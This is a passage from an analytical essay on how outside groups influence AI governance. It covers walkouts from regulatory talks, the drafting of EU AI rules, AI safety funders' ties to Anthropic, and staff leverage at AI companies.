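The ladder ranks formal powers, but people without such powers sometimes change a plan. Planners in Denver wanted to offer consumer education because local shops overcharged. Residents explained that the shops also gave credit and cashed checks, and the planners agreed to create credit institutions instead. Consultation probably works best in cases like this, where officials are mistaken but have no strong interest in keeping their original plan.

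### Four questions about influence

Arnstein's cases suggest a practical test of whether participants had influence:

1. Who set the agenda? At a meeting in New Haven, officials asked residents to raise their hands if they favored a health clinic, but the residents had played no part in drawing up the proposal.
2. Who could veto the result?
3. What changed between the draft and the final text, and who had asked for the change?
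4. What happened when a participant left or threatened to leave?

Residents of North Philadelphia did well on all four. The city asked community leaders to endorse an application of more than 400 pages that it had written without them. The leaders threatened to organize a protest, so officials gave them time to propose changes. The residents rewrote the section on participation, and the city sent their version to Washington word for word. Their organization gained five of eleven seats on the policy committee and more than $20,000 a month, which paid for its own organizers and planners. No plan could go to the city council until the residents had reviewed it and settled any differences, although the council kept the final say.

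This is a clear case of participants changing an outcome by threatening trouble outside the meeting. Arnstein reports that about fifteen of the first seventy-five Model Cities shared significant power with residents, and that angry demands from citizens led to this in all but one of the fifteen. But in Philadelphia, federal officials had the residents' role cut back in 1969, and the residents' organization went to court.

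### Two walkouts

In February 2014 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce, brought companies and privacy advocates together to write rules for commercial facial recognition. NTIA's official record, *Privacy Multistakeholder Process*, gives the goal as a "voluntary, enforceable code of conduct." Nine advocates withdrew together in June 2015. According to their joint statement, EFF's *Privacy advocates statement on NTIA facial recognition process* (2015), industry representatives could not agree on any concrete situation in which a company should need someone's consent, even when it tracks strangers on a public street and identifies them by name. Grant (2015), in *Statement by Susan Grant on the Decision to Withdraw*, blamed the design of the talks, which gave companies no incentive to accept limits on their business.

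Next TV's *Consumer Groups Opt Out of Facial Recognition Talks* reports that the agency said it was disappointed but signaled that the talks would go on. The remaining participants finished in June 2016 with three pages of "best practices." Inside Privacy's *NTIA multistakeholder group reaches consensus on best practices for commercial use* reports that industry groups praised them. Critics who had left the talks responded in Consumer Federation of America's *Statement on NTIA Privacy Best Practice Recommendations for Commercial Facial Recognition Use* (2016) that the text merely "encouraged" companies to "consider" most issues. It did not encourage them to ask for consent, or to let people correct or delete their facial data.

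The advocates had evidently lost the argument about consent before they left, so their absence does not explain why consent was omitted. They might have won concessions on correction and deletion by staying. But the Illinois legislature had already achieved more than the talks did, with a 2008 law requiring companies to get consent to collect facial data. Facebook later paid $650 million to settle a lawsuit under that law.

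In the second walkout, the digital rights group Access Now resigned from the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition of technology companies, researchers and civil society groups, on October 13, 2020, after about a year as a member. In its letter, Access Now wrote that civil society had an "increasingly smaller role" and that it had not seen the Partnership change the attitudes of member companies. It also wanted a ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance. Partnership on AI's *Industry and Civil Society Organizations Demystify Facial Recognition Systems* (2020) presented the coalition's explanation of the technology as a shared language for discussion. But the coalition took no position on whether anyone should use the technology, according to VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI*.

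Access Now had campaigned for the ban as a member, so membership had not silenced it. The following June it helped lead an open letter in which more than 170 organizations demanded a ban (Amnesty International, 2021). It could perhaps have done this without resigning, but leaving let its staff spend their time where they expected to achieve more. The resignation letter also gives only Access Now's account, and other members may have found the Partnership more useful.

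### How the EU's "red lines" disappeared

The European Commission set up its High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018 to write ethics guidelines and then recommend policies, according to Smuha's *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019). In *AI at the service of society* (2019), a presentation to the European Parliament, Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, counted 23 members from companies, 19 from universities and 10 from civil society.

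For *No red lines*, Klöver and Fanta interviewed Metzinger and other members about the drafting. Metzinger said that he and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had the task of defining "red lines," things nobody in Europe should do with AI. They held workshops and proposed several, including research on autonomous weapons, government scoring of citizens, automated identification of people by their faces, and AI systems that hide that they are AI. Industry representatives then pressed to have the term removed. The final guidelines used neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable" and instead described "concerns" and "tensions" to be weighed against one another.

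Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organization BEUC, another member, gave a similar account and named the head of the lobby group Digitaleurope as a leading opponent of the term. The lobbyist declined to comment. Metzinger and Pachl both lost the argument, but the term's absence supports their account.

The same group also dropped a section on long-term risks, in which Metzinger and others had warned that AI systems might eventually become independent of human control. The ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to withdraw if the warnings stayed, and the group reduced the warnings to a footnote. Two academics without a company behind them thus had something close to a veto, probably because a document on ethics would have lost credibility if well-known ethicists had resigned over it. The episode suggests that industry was not alone in weakening the guidelines.

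Metzinger defined "ethics washing" as organizing ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace regulation. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, Haggstrom (2019) shared Metzinger's disappointment, having helped him with text that the group drafting the guidelines did not use. Yet Metzinger also called the guidelines the best in the world on the subject, in an op-ed excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*.

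Regulation followed, which makes the term harder to apply. The expert group's own policy recommendations, published in June 2019, called for a ban on mass scoring of individuals. In 2020, two ethicists from the group still complained in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* that the Commission had not listened to its experts. But the AI Act of 2024 banned social scoring, limited live facial recognition by police in public places, and required companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. Three of the four red lines therefore returned in some form, but the Act does not cover military uses.

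EU legislators also listed the group's seven principles, such as human oversight and transparency, in Recital 27 of the AI Act. A recital helps courts interpret a law but creates no duties. This reference is good evidence that lawmakers used the group's work, but weaker evidence that the group's members caused the bans, since outside groups such as Access Now were campaigning for similar rules.

### Drafting the EU code of practice

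The AI Act left many details about general-purpose models to a voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Thirteen experts appointed by the Commission began drafting the code in September 2024, and about 1,000 participants gave feedback, according to Euronews (2025).

Participants did not have equal access. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation with the German group LobbyControl, found that companies that build general-purpose AI models had their own workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) also lists these workshops as a source of feedback. About 350 other organizations attended larger meetings, where they submitted questions in advance and voted on which ones the organizers should answer. During the meetings, they could react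 with emojis but could not unmute themselves or post comments. Civil society groups got one workshop of their own, after the third draft, and learned there that only minor changes were still possible.

Google complained of the opposite problem, that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers. This was true, but a head count means little when the smaller group meets the drafters separately. Comparing the drafts gives a better idea of who had influence:

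| Subject | Second draft | Third draft, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | A risk companies must assess | A risk for "potential consideration" |
| Training data from third parties | Copyright "due diligence" | "Reasonable efforts" to obtain adequate information |
| Uses of a model that infringe copyright | Prohibited | "Reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk of infringing output |

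Google and Microsoft had requested the change on discrimination in identical words, and both had objected to the copyright duties. Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying and relied partly on anonymous interviews, but the drafts show the changes. The companies' requests may not have been decisive, because the Commission was also trying to make Europe more competitive and faced pressure from the US government. A letter from the US mission to the EU, reported in late April, came too late to have influenced the third draft.

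The companies' main advantage was that a voluntary code is useless if nobody signs it. Meta's chief lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on its own participation. One civil society representative told the investigators that if the companies refused, the code would be "a joke." The companies had the kind of leverage that Piven calls interdependent power.

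The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dates the final text to July 10, 2025. According to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*, Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the AI Act, said that he and his colleagues had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright, and that model providers had also won "important concessions." Amazon, Google and Microsoft signed, according to EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice*. Meta refused, but the code went ahead anyway, and the refusal had less effect than the threat to leave had during the drafting.

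Outsiders have since used complaints to contest both the drafting process and the resulting EU AI code. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl had prepared a complaint about consultants hired to support the drafting. It was addressed to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. The lead consultancy had won an award as a Microsoft partner, but a professor of public management told the investigators that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*, the Ombudswoman opened an inquiry in February 2026 into a different complaint, from a member of the European Parliament. The inquiry concerns whether the code excuses companies from keeping energy-use records that the AI Act requires.

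### Summits and the United Nations

Governments have negotiated more visible agreements at international summits, but these are not binding. At Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration on AI risks. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made voluntary safety commitments. The United States and Britain declined to sign the closing statement of the Paris summit in February 2025. A year later in New Delhi, more than 80 countries endorsed another voluntary declaration. The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a regular Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025, but neither can impose rules on countries or companies.

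The host government largely sets a summit's agenda, and earlier drafts of a declaration seldom become public, so it is hard to trace what any outside group changed by attending. A summit can still affect binding rules elsewhere. At the Paris summit, US Vice President JD Vance warned that European regulation could "kill" AI, and EU commissioner Henna Virkkunen promised that the code of practice would not create "any extra burden," according to Corporate Europe Observatory. The code's third draft, which was weaker, appeared the next month.

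### Participation inside AI companies

AI companies also invite outsiders to advise on their products. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) warned of "participation-washing," in which companies mislabel efforts as participation, carry them out weakly, or use them to make participants appear to support aims already decided. Several of the paper's authors worked at Google or its AI lab DeepMind.

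For *Going public* (2023), Groves, Peppin and colleagues interviewed nine people at commercial AI labs and three outside experts between September 2022 and January 2023. Interviewees mentioned consultation more often than any other method of participation, and it was usually with specialists rather than the public. None of the participation they described gave the public power over decisions. One employee recalled being told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. Most interviewees had a known interest in the subject, so participation was probably even rarer elsewhere in the industry.

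Groves and colleagues also sorted the methods onto Arnstein's ladder, placing citizens' juries under citizen power and surveys under nonparticipation. But Arnstein treated surveys as a form of consultation, and a jury whose verdict a company can ignore is also advisory. The four questions avoid the problem of classifying by method because they concern what participants could do in a particular case.

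*The Right to AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) reviewed earlier findings and concluded that AI developers often do no more than inform or consult users. *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026) describes an academic project in Montréal that went further. Over two years, members of 30 community organizations proposed 634 concepts for judging public spaces. The researchers reduced these to six criteria, collected 37,710 comparisons between images, and used them to adjust an image-generating model.

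Residents helped set the agenda and measurably changed a model's output. At a workshop, they preferred the adjusted model in 700 judgments and the original in 300, but were neutral in 1,100, more than half the total. The test took place outside a company, so nobody had to choose between the residents' wishes and revenue.

### When to stay

Participants have reasons to stay in a process they do not control. They learn what companies and officials are planning, and they meet people who may be useful later. Access Now acknowledged both benefits even as it resigned. Wording from a weak document can also enter a later law, as the EU expert group's principles did. If participants leave, industry may take their seats. Reporters Without Borders walked out of the talks on the EU code, but others stayed because they feared the minimum standards would fall further without them. One of them admitted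 that staying let the drafters "rubber stamp" the process.

What a group gives up by taking part depends on what else its people could be doing. Civil society organizations often had only one or two people following the whole code, and deadlines were short. According to Arnstein, partnership works best when representatives answer to an organized community and can pay their own leaders and experts. A group without these resources may use up its staff's time in meetings and still have little effect on the text.

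A credible threat to leave can achieve more than staying quietly or leaving, but only if the organizers need the group's name, signature or cooperation. The NTIA could finish its process without the privacy advocates, while the EU's drafters needed at least some large companies to sign. Groups without that leverage can divide the work, with some staying to follow the drafts and others campaigning outside for binding law.

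## Evidence on professional AI safety policy work

Many AI safety groups have closer ties to AI companies than a committee seat would give them. They share donors and former colleagues with Anthropic, the frontier developer of the Claude models. Some prominent people in AI safety now argue that these close ties have weakened the field.

### Money, careers and protests

The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Their foundation has no staff and works closely with Coefficient, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. Coefficient has directed more than $8 billion since 2014, but Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, notes that this includes global health and animal welfare. Longterm Wiki's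 *Dustin Moskovitz* puts Coefficient's 2024 grants for technical AI safety research at about $50 million, or about $64 million by a broader count. One grant can support a whole organization, as with Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated a security breach involving OpenAI's AI agents. It runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient, according to Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*.

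Open Philanthropy helped fund the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which has placed fellows with technical expertise in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks since 2022. The number of placements is weak evidence of influence, because an office might have made the same decisions without its fellow.

People also move between nonprofits, companies and government. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found a research nonprofit and in 2024 became head of safety at the US government's AI institute. Holden Karnofsky, who helped build Open Philanthropy, left it in 2024 for a think tank. He explained in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* that Open Philanthropy would benefit from less ambiguity about his role in its grants, especially because he was married to the president of a major AI company, Anthropic. He joined Anthropic in 2025.

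Turnout is the best available measure of the protest groups, and it is low. In March 2026, a rally outside Anthropic's San Francisco office against the AI race drew between a few dozen and a couple hundred people, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Holly Elmore, head of PauseAI US, has said its protests are often very small because people who truly understand the issue "tend to not like protesting."

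### Donors' shares in Anthropic

AI safety donors helped start Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds AI safety research, led the company's first investment round, a $124 million round announced in May 2021, and Moskovitz took part. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder Sam Bankman-Fried was then a major donor to the field, invested about $500 million in 2022. FTX's bankruptcy estate sold those shares in 2024.

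Moskovitz also attended board meetings as a nonvoting observer, according to a *New York Times* article quoted in Jacobine's *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (2026). In 2025 he and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake, then worth about $500 million, into a nonprofit they have not named. A spokesperson said they wanted to avoid profiting personally. They remain connected to Anthropic because the nonprofit will have more to give away if the company does well.

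Anthropic listed its shares on November 19, 2026, raising more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*. Its seven founders say they will give away 80 percent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price. Pollard also reports that the company plans to put 5 percent of its shares into a public benefit fund and matches employees' gifts of shares. Weinberg, in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, reports that Anthropic showed prospective investors a non-cash expense for these gifts.

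Little of this money has reached nonprofits yet, since many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Nobody knows how much will go to AI safety, but 1 percent of the founders' pledge would be $1.1 billion, roughly twenty times what Open Philanthropy committed to technical safety research in 2024. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* describes Coefficient as a favorite of Anthropic executives and likely to be one of two main vehicles for the new giving. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in July that he did not expect Coefficient to be "overwhelmingly dominant."

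Before the listing, the field's financial ties to Anthropic ran mainly through a few wealthy investors. Now many of the field's likely donors have their savings in Anthropic stock. Journalists who cover the subject can also have ties to the same donors. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that the biosecurity researcher Jeff Kaufman started a discussion among effective altruists about the coming donations, and discloses that Kaufman had donated to Transformer's publisher.

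### The charge that the field is too close to Anthropic

Effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, supplied much of AI safety's early talent and money. Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement has grown too close to AI companies and is too willing to let AI inherit the future, and wants "humanists" to lead instead. Jacob Davis complains in Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) that effective altruists increasingly give their money to other effective altruists.

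The activist group PauseAI makes this charge. Elmore has broken with effective altruists over their friendliness to AI companies. She thinks insiders who expect to change a company's agenda are deluded, and that only outside regulation can control the industry. Her colleague Felix de Simone told Transformer that some people in AI safety still see certain companies as "good guys," although all of them are in the same dangerous race.

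The most prominent criticism came on November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organized *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signers declare that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and accuse it of using safety branding to court investors, employees and the public. It had more than 1,000 signatories within a week. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, summarizes the organizers' three charges:

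- Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the work of building better AI systems, but presents it to investors as a core advantage.
- It dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026.
- It lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

The second charge is accurate. Anthropic's lobbying record is more mixed. In 2024 it asked California legislators to remove some enforcement powers from a safety bill, SB 1047, then wrote that the amended version's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In 2025 it endorsed a milder bill, SB 53. The complaint in the statement is somewhat different, namely that Anthropic lobbied for "self-serving regulation."

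All three charges concern Anthropic's conduct, so they support a claim of co-optation only if safety groups helped with that conduct or kept quiet about it.

Allies of the Trump administration accuse safety groups of nearly the opposite: capturing government and other institutions. *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings* (Sankar, 2026), by an executive at the software company Palantir, calls effective altruism "the unseen force driving AI safety discourse." *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) covers the administration's attacks on the movement for promoting AI "doom." For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) collected more than 10,000 social media posts and traced much of this campaign to accounts with ties to the White House, the AI industry and its political groups. Johnston is not neutral, since he runs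 a watchdog group that criticizes AI companies and signed the statement against Anthropic. If safety groups had captured government, that would count against the claim of co-optation, because a co-opted group gets access without matching power.

### Replies from defenders of insider work

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, left Open Philanthropy at the end of October 2025 to help Anthropic design Claude's character. He accepts in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that frontier developers speed up a race and may eventually build AI that destroys humanity. But he thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, because it can do useful things that outsiders cannot, such as setting an example in testing for danger and sharing credible evidence of it. He is less sure of this than he would like to be, but he also thinks someone can do good work inside a harmful institution.

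Carlsmith accepts the critics' point that Anthropic may be absorbing too much of the field's talent, which could encourage groupthink and make people less willing to criticize the company, and he admits that he is adding to the problem. He negotiated the right to publish freely on AI without the company's approval, except about his own work there, and says that losing this freedom would be a strong reason to leave. A reader commenting on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* asked why he was comfortable taking shares in the company, since he might lose a great deal of money if he concluded that further training was unsafe. Carlsmith had said that he would keep his finances secure enough to leave or to see the shares lose value, but that there was still some risk the shares would distort his incentives.

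His argument that Anthropic does more good than harm depends on imagining how AI would have developed without the company, which nobody can check. His promise to keep speaking freely is easier to test, because readers can compare what he publishes before and after joining.

Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, objects to the popular movement that critics propose instead. He told Transformer that a movement trying to address everyone's concerns would probably drop extinction risk, and that causes that draw crowds, such as stopping data centers, do not necessarily make good policy. In his view, the field's main assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and a badly run movement could damage both. Alex McCoy, who works on coalitions for the advocacy group Humans First, calls this "anti-politics" and replies that Congress will legislate on AI anyway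 and will listen to whichever organized constituencies show up.

Leicht's fear has some basis. A 2025 poll found that extinction risk ranked last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group. But the finding also supports McCoy's position, because a cause the public ranks last may need allies to get any attention.

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the writer Scott Alexander (2026) argues against the theory that companies invented the danger to advertise their products or to get rid of smaller rivals through regulation. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half saw at least a 10 percent chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly bad. He also cites a discussion from 2013, before Anthropic existed, in which Dario Amodei, now its chief executive, debated the risks of superintelligence.

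This is a good reply to the claim that the warnings are insincere, but it does not answer Williams or Elmore. A founder can sincerely fear AI and still build a company that absorbs people who might otherwise have opposed it.

### What insiders have won

Insider work is easier to defend if it has produced rules that require companies to do things they would not have done otherwise. The table covers the main American and British examples.

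| Measure | Binding? | Cost to developers | Status by December 2026 | Role of outside pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute (2023) | No; companies choose whether to give access | Staff time and early access to models | Operating | Public letters from scientists; little protest |
| US government AI institute (2023) | No | Staff time and early access to models | Renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 | Public letters from scientists; little protest |
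| Voluntary commitments to the White House (2023) and at Seoul (2024) | No | Low | No enforcement; President Trump revoked the related executive order in 2025 | Pressure from governments |
| Anthropic's scaling policy (2023) | No; the company can rewrite it | Potentially very high, if it had forced a pause | In use without the unilateral pause pledge | None strong enough to preserve the pledge |
| California's SB 1047 | Would have been | High: safety plans, audits, a way to shut models down, lawsuits by the state | Vetoed in September 2024 | Strong: actors, a union and AI company employees for it; most large developers against |
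| California's SB 53 | Yes | Low: publish safety plans, report serious incidents; fines of up to $1 million per violation | Took effect in January 2026 | Some: advocacy groups sponsored it |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes | Low: similar duties; fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations | Signed in December 2025; takes effect in January 2027 | Some: advocacy groups for it; industry lobbying against |

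None of these measures has both imposed a high cost and had the force of law. SB 1047 would have done both, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The two laws that passed mainly require companies to publish plans and report incidents. A $1 million fine is about a thousandth of 1 percent of what Anthropic raised in its listing. Edelman would probably call such laws reassuring, but SB 53 also protects employees who report dangers, and incident reports could give legislators a basis for stricter rules.

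Anthropic's scaling policy is the clearest example of a gain that did not last. The company originally promised to pause training or deployment if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. It withdrew the unilateral part of the promise in February 2026, arguing that stopping alone made little sense while competitors continued. That may be correct, but the company also had competitors when it made the promise. Acemoglu and Robinson's theory predicts that such a promise will weaken as it becomes more expensive to keep, because nobody outside the company can enforce it.

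SB 53 would not have prevented the change. It requires large developers to follow the safety plans they publish, but they can revise a plan if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. A company's promises to its own safety staff can be equally fragile. In 2023 OpenAI promised a new safety team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, but dissolved the team less than a year later.

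The government institutes have lasted longer. According to Transformer, the UK institute recruited strong technical staff from leading AI companies and became a model for similar bodies elsewhere. The institute gives the government its own source of information about AI models, which a protest group could not easily provide. But it needs companies' cooperation to get early access to models, and it cannot order them to delay a release.

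Although SB 1047 failed, lawmakers returned to the subject within a year, and outside pressure for the first bill may have helped the second. Outside allies have also protected what insiders won. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, after state officials of both parties and child safety groups had objected. AI safety groups alone would have struggled to produce such a vote. The protection is incomplete, since President Trump ordered the Justice Department that December to challenge state AI laws in court.

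### The calls to slow down

The insiders' biggest success appears to have come in the autumn of 2026. On September 12, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He argued that AI had been advancing drastically fast since about the summer and that work on preventing its risks needed time to catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favorably, and Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reported that the call was gaining support across the industry.

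The best evidence of insider influence is how long Amodei has held such views. Alexander quotes a 2017 interview in which Amodei, then an OpenAI employee, worried about how to get competing AI developers to cooperate on safety. That year he also hired an adviser who suggested that OpenAI build a coalition of developers to avoid an arms race. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, reportedly kept asking how the company could raise more money. Nine years later Altman, the company's chief executive, endorsed a similar idea.

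Pressure from employees and the public is another explanation. More than 1,000 employees of AI companies had endorsed the same idea in July, and on September 8 an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned with a public warning that people viewed 173 million times. Johnston cites polling from Blue Rose Research that suggests AI's importance to the public rose more in one week than it had in the past year. Coxon resigned only four days before the essay, so Amodei may already have been writing it, but the employees' appeal had been public for much longer.

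There are also reasons to see the calls as a symbolic concession. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was leading the race he wanted to slow and preparing to sell shares, and asks whether the industry should police itself. A limit on everyone's pace could also preserve Anthropic's lead, and the company had already dropped its promise to pause alone in February.

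In November, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes principles for legislation and lists steps that Anthropic has taken voluntarily. As of early December 2026, the calls for pacing have led to proposals and voluntary steps, but no law limits how quickly a company may improve its models.

So far, the calls fit the definition of a symbolic concession, although a sincere proposal would look the same at this stage. They may still matter, because a chief executive who has publicly asked for limits will find it harder to oppose a bill that imposes them. Stronger evidence of sincerity would be a company delaying a profitable model for safety reasons, or lobbying for a law that lets regulators order such a delay.

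### Effects on talent, money and criticism

AI safety had no sizable protest movement for insider work to demobilize. The remaining worry is that insider work kept one from forming, either by absorbing people and money or by discouraging criticism.

Many people concerned about AI risk have gone to work at AI companies, and Carlsmith's own account supports the claim that Anthropic has attracted many of them. It is less clear what they would have done otherwise. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* gives another reason for the move. Training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialized chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, so researchers who want to study the newest systems feel they have to work in industry. If the companies had not hired them, most of these researchers would probably have become academics rather than protest organizers. Outside campaigns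 would lose more if a company hired a policy specialist or a well-known writer.

The evidence about funding is also incomplete. The field's largest known grants go to research and policy organizations, much as outside funding for civil rights went mainly to moderate groups. This shows that donors preferred professional work, but not that they diverted money from protest, since they might never have funded protesters. To show diversion, a researcher would need to find rejected applications, or grants that a funder ended after a group became more confrontational.

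Donors' ties to Anthropic do not seem to have determined every grant. Open Philanthropy gave the Center for AI Safety about $5 million in 2022, when Moskovitz already owned Anthropic shares, and the center later organized the statement against Anthropic. Moskovitz has also said publicly that AI and Anthropic are moving too fast for society to control. But a funder cannot know what a group will say four years later, so the grant is weak evidence that donors tolerate criticism of Anthropic.

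The statement also shows that open criticism continues within the field. Its signers include leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and PauseAI, as well as Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before becoming chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute. Criticism of the insider strategy predates the dispute over the listing. Transformer describes a survey from about 2024 in which 17 prominent AI safety experts named being "too insular" as one of the field's main mistakes. One of them, Daniel Filan, said that people would suspect a problem if the three biggest oil companies had all been founded by people deeply worried about climate change.

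The names missing from the statement are harder to interpret. Its website lists about ninety prominent signers, and none gives an affiliation with Coefficient Giving, Redwood Research or METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. People at those organizations may have held back because they depend on Coefficient's money or on access to Anthropic's systems, but they may also think the statement is wrong, or that evaluators should not sign petitions about companies they evaluate.

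There is direct evidence that OpenAI discouraged criticism. It asked departing employees to sign agreements not to disparage it, and Alexander reports that Daniel Kokotajlo refused in 2024, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. For Anthropic, the evidence is mainly Carlsmith's concern about informal pressure and critics' assertions that friends and colleagues hold back criticism.

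Professional organizations also limit what their staff say. The Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman, a former television producer, to run its public engagement, then parted with him a little over two weeks later when recordings surfaced of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the words, and he later signed the center's statement against Anthropic. A volunteer group that opposes violence might also have parted with him.

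The field's recent history also makes it hard to argue that insider work prevented a movement. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who long treated public persuasion as a distraction, have turned to it, and Soares spoke at the March rally. If access had co-opted the field's leaders, we would expect fewer of them to turn to the public as the companies grow richer. But insider work could still have delayed a movement by years, and researchers cannot measure that delay without a comparable field that campaigned publicly from the start.

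## Who could withhold cooperation from AI development

A public campaign for AI safety will have little leverage unless some of the people it reaches can withhold something developers need. Transformer names customers, workers, investors and voters as the groups with the most leverage over AI companies, ahead of researchers who write papers. Piven's idea of interdependent power is one way to check this claim.

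A group's power to influence AI developers by withholding cooperation depends on what developers need from it, how quickly they could replace it, whether its members can act together, and what those members would lose by refusing. What the group has already won helps test these judgments. Refusal here excludes violence, and the protest group PauseAI condemned the firebomb attack on Sam Altman's San Francisco home in April 2026.

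### Research staff

Relatively few people know how to train the largest AI models, and a developer that lost most of those it employs would need months or years to replace them. They work in the same buildings and can organize a petition within hours, though hardly any belong to a union.

In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Separately, nine engineers refused to build a security feature that Google needed for sensitive military contracts, and the company postponed it. That June Google said it would let the Maven contract expire, then published principles that ruled out building AI weapons. But other contractors continued the program, and Google dropped the weapons pledge in February 2025. It had also become less tolerant of protest, firing about fifty employees in 2024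 after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government.

OpenAI's staff showed much greater power in November 2023. The board of the nonprofit that controlled the company dismissed Altman as chief executive, and within three days more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless he returned and the board resigned. They risked little by threatening to leave, because Microsoft had offered them all jobs. They also stood to gain from his return, because a planned sale of employees' shares depended on the company staying intact. Altman was back within five days. Two of the directors who left had ties to the AI safety field, so in the clearest case of staff successfully using their leverage at a frontier developer, they weakened the board that was supposed to oversee it.

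Staff have since made several appeals without threatening to leave. In February 2026 the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to allow the use of its models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and Anthropic refused. Engadget reported that more than 450 people, almost 400 of them from Google, had signed a letter urging Google and OpenAI to refuse too. The number later neared a thousand, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Both companies were reportedly negotiating at the time to accept the terms Anthropic had rejected.

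In the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 employees of frontier developers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, so the statement was not much of a threat against management.

Jacob Coxon quit after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, most recently working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, reports that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested. He still had shares in OpenAI, which presumably made the loss easier to bear. Other researchers have resigned over safety, but most had worked long enough to keep their stock.

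Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger but stayed. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that such people stay because they think a less careful competitor would take the lead if they stopped. That belief makes a strike at one company unattractive even to employees who think the whole industry should slow down. They would have to coordinate with staff at rival companies, and the 2026 letters suggest that they can, at least for a petition.

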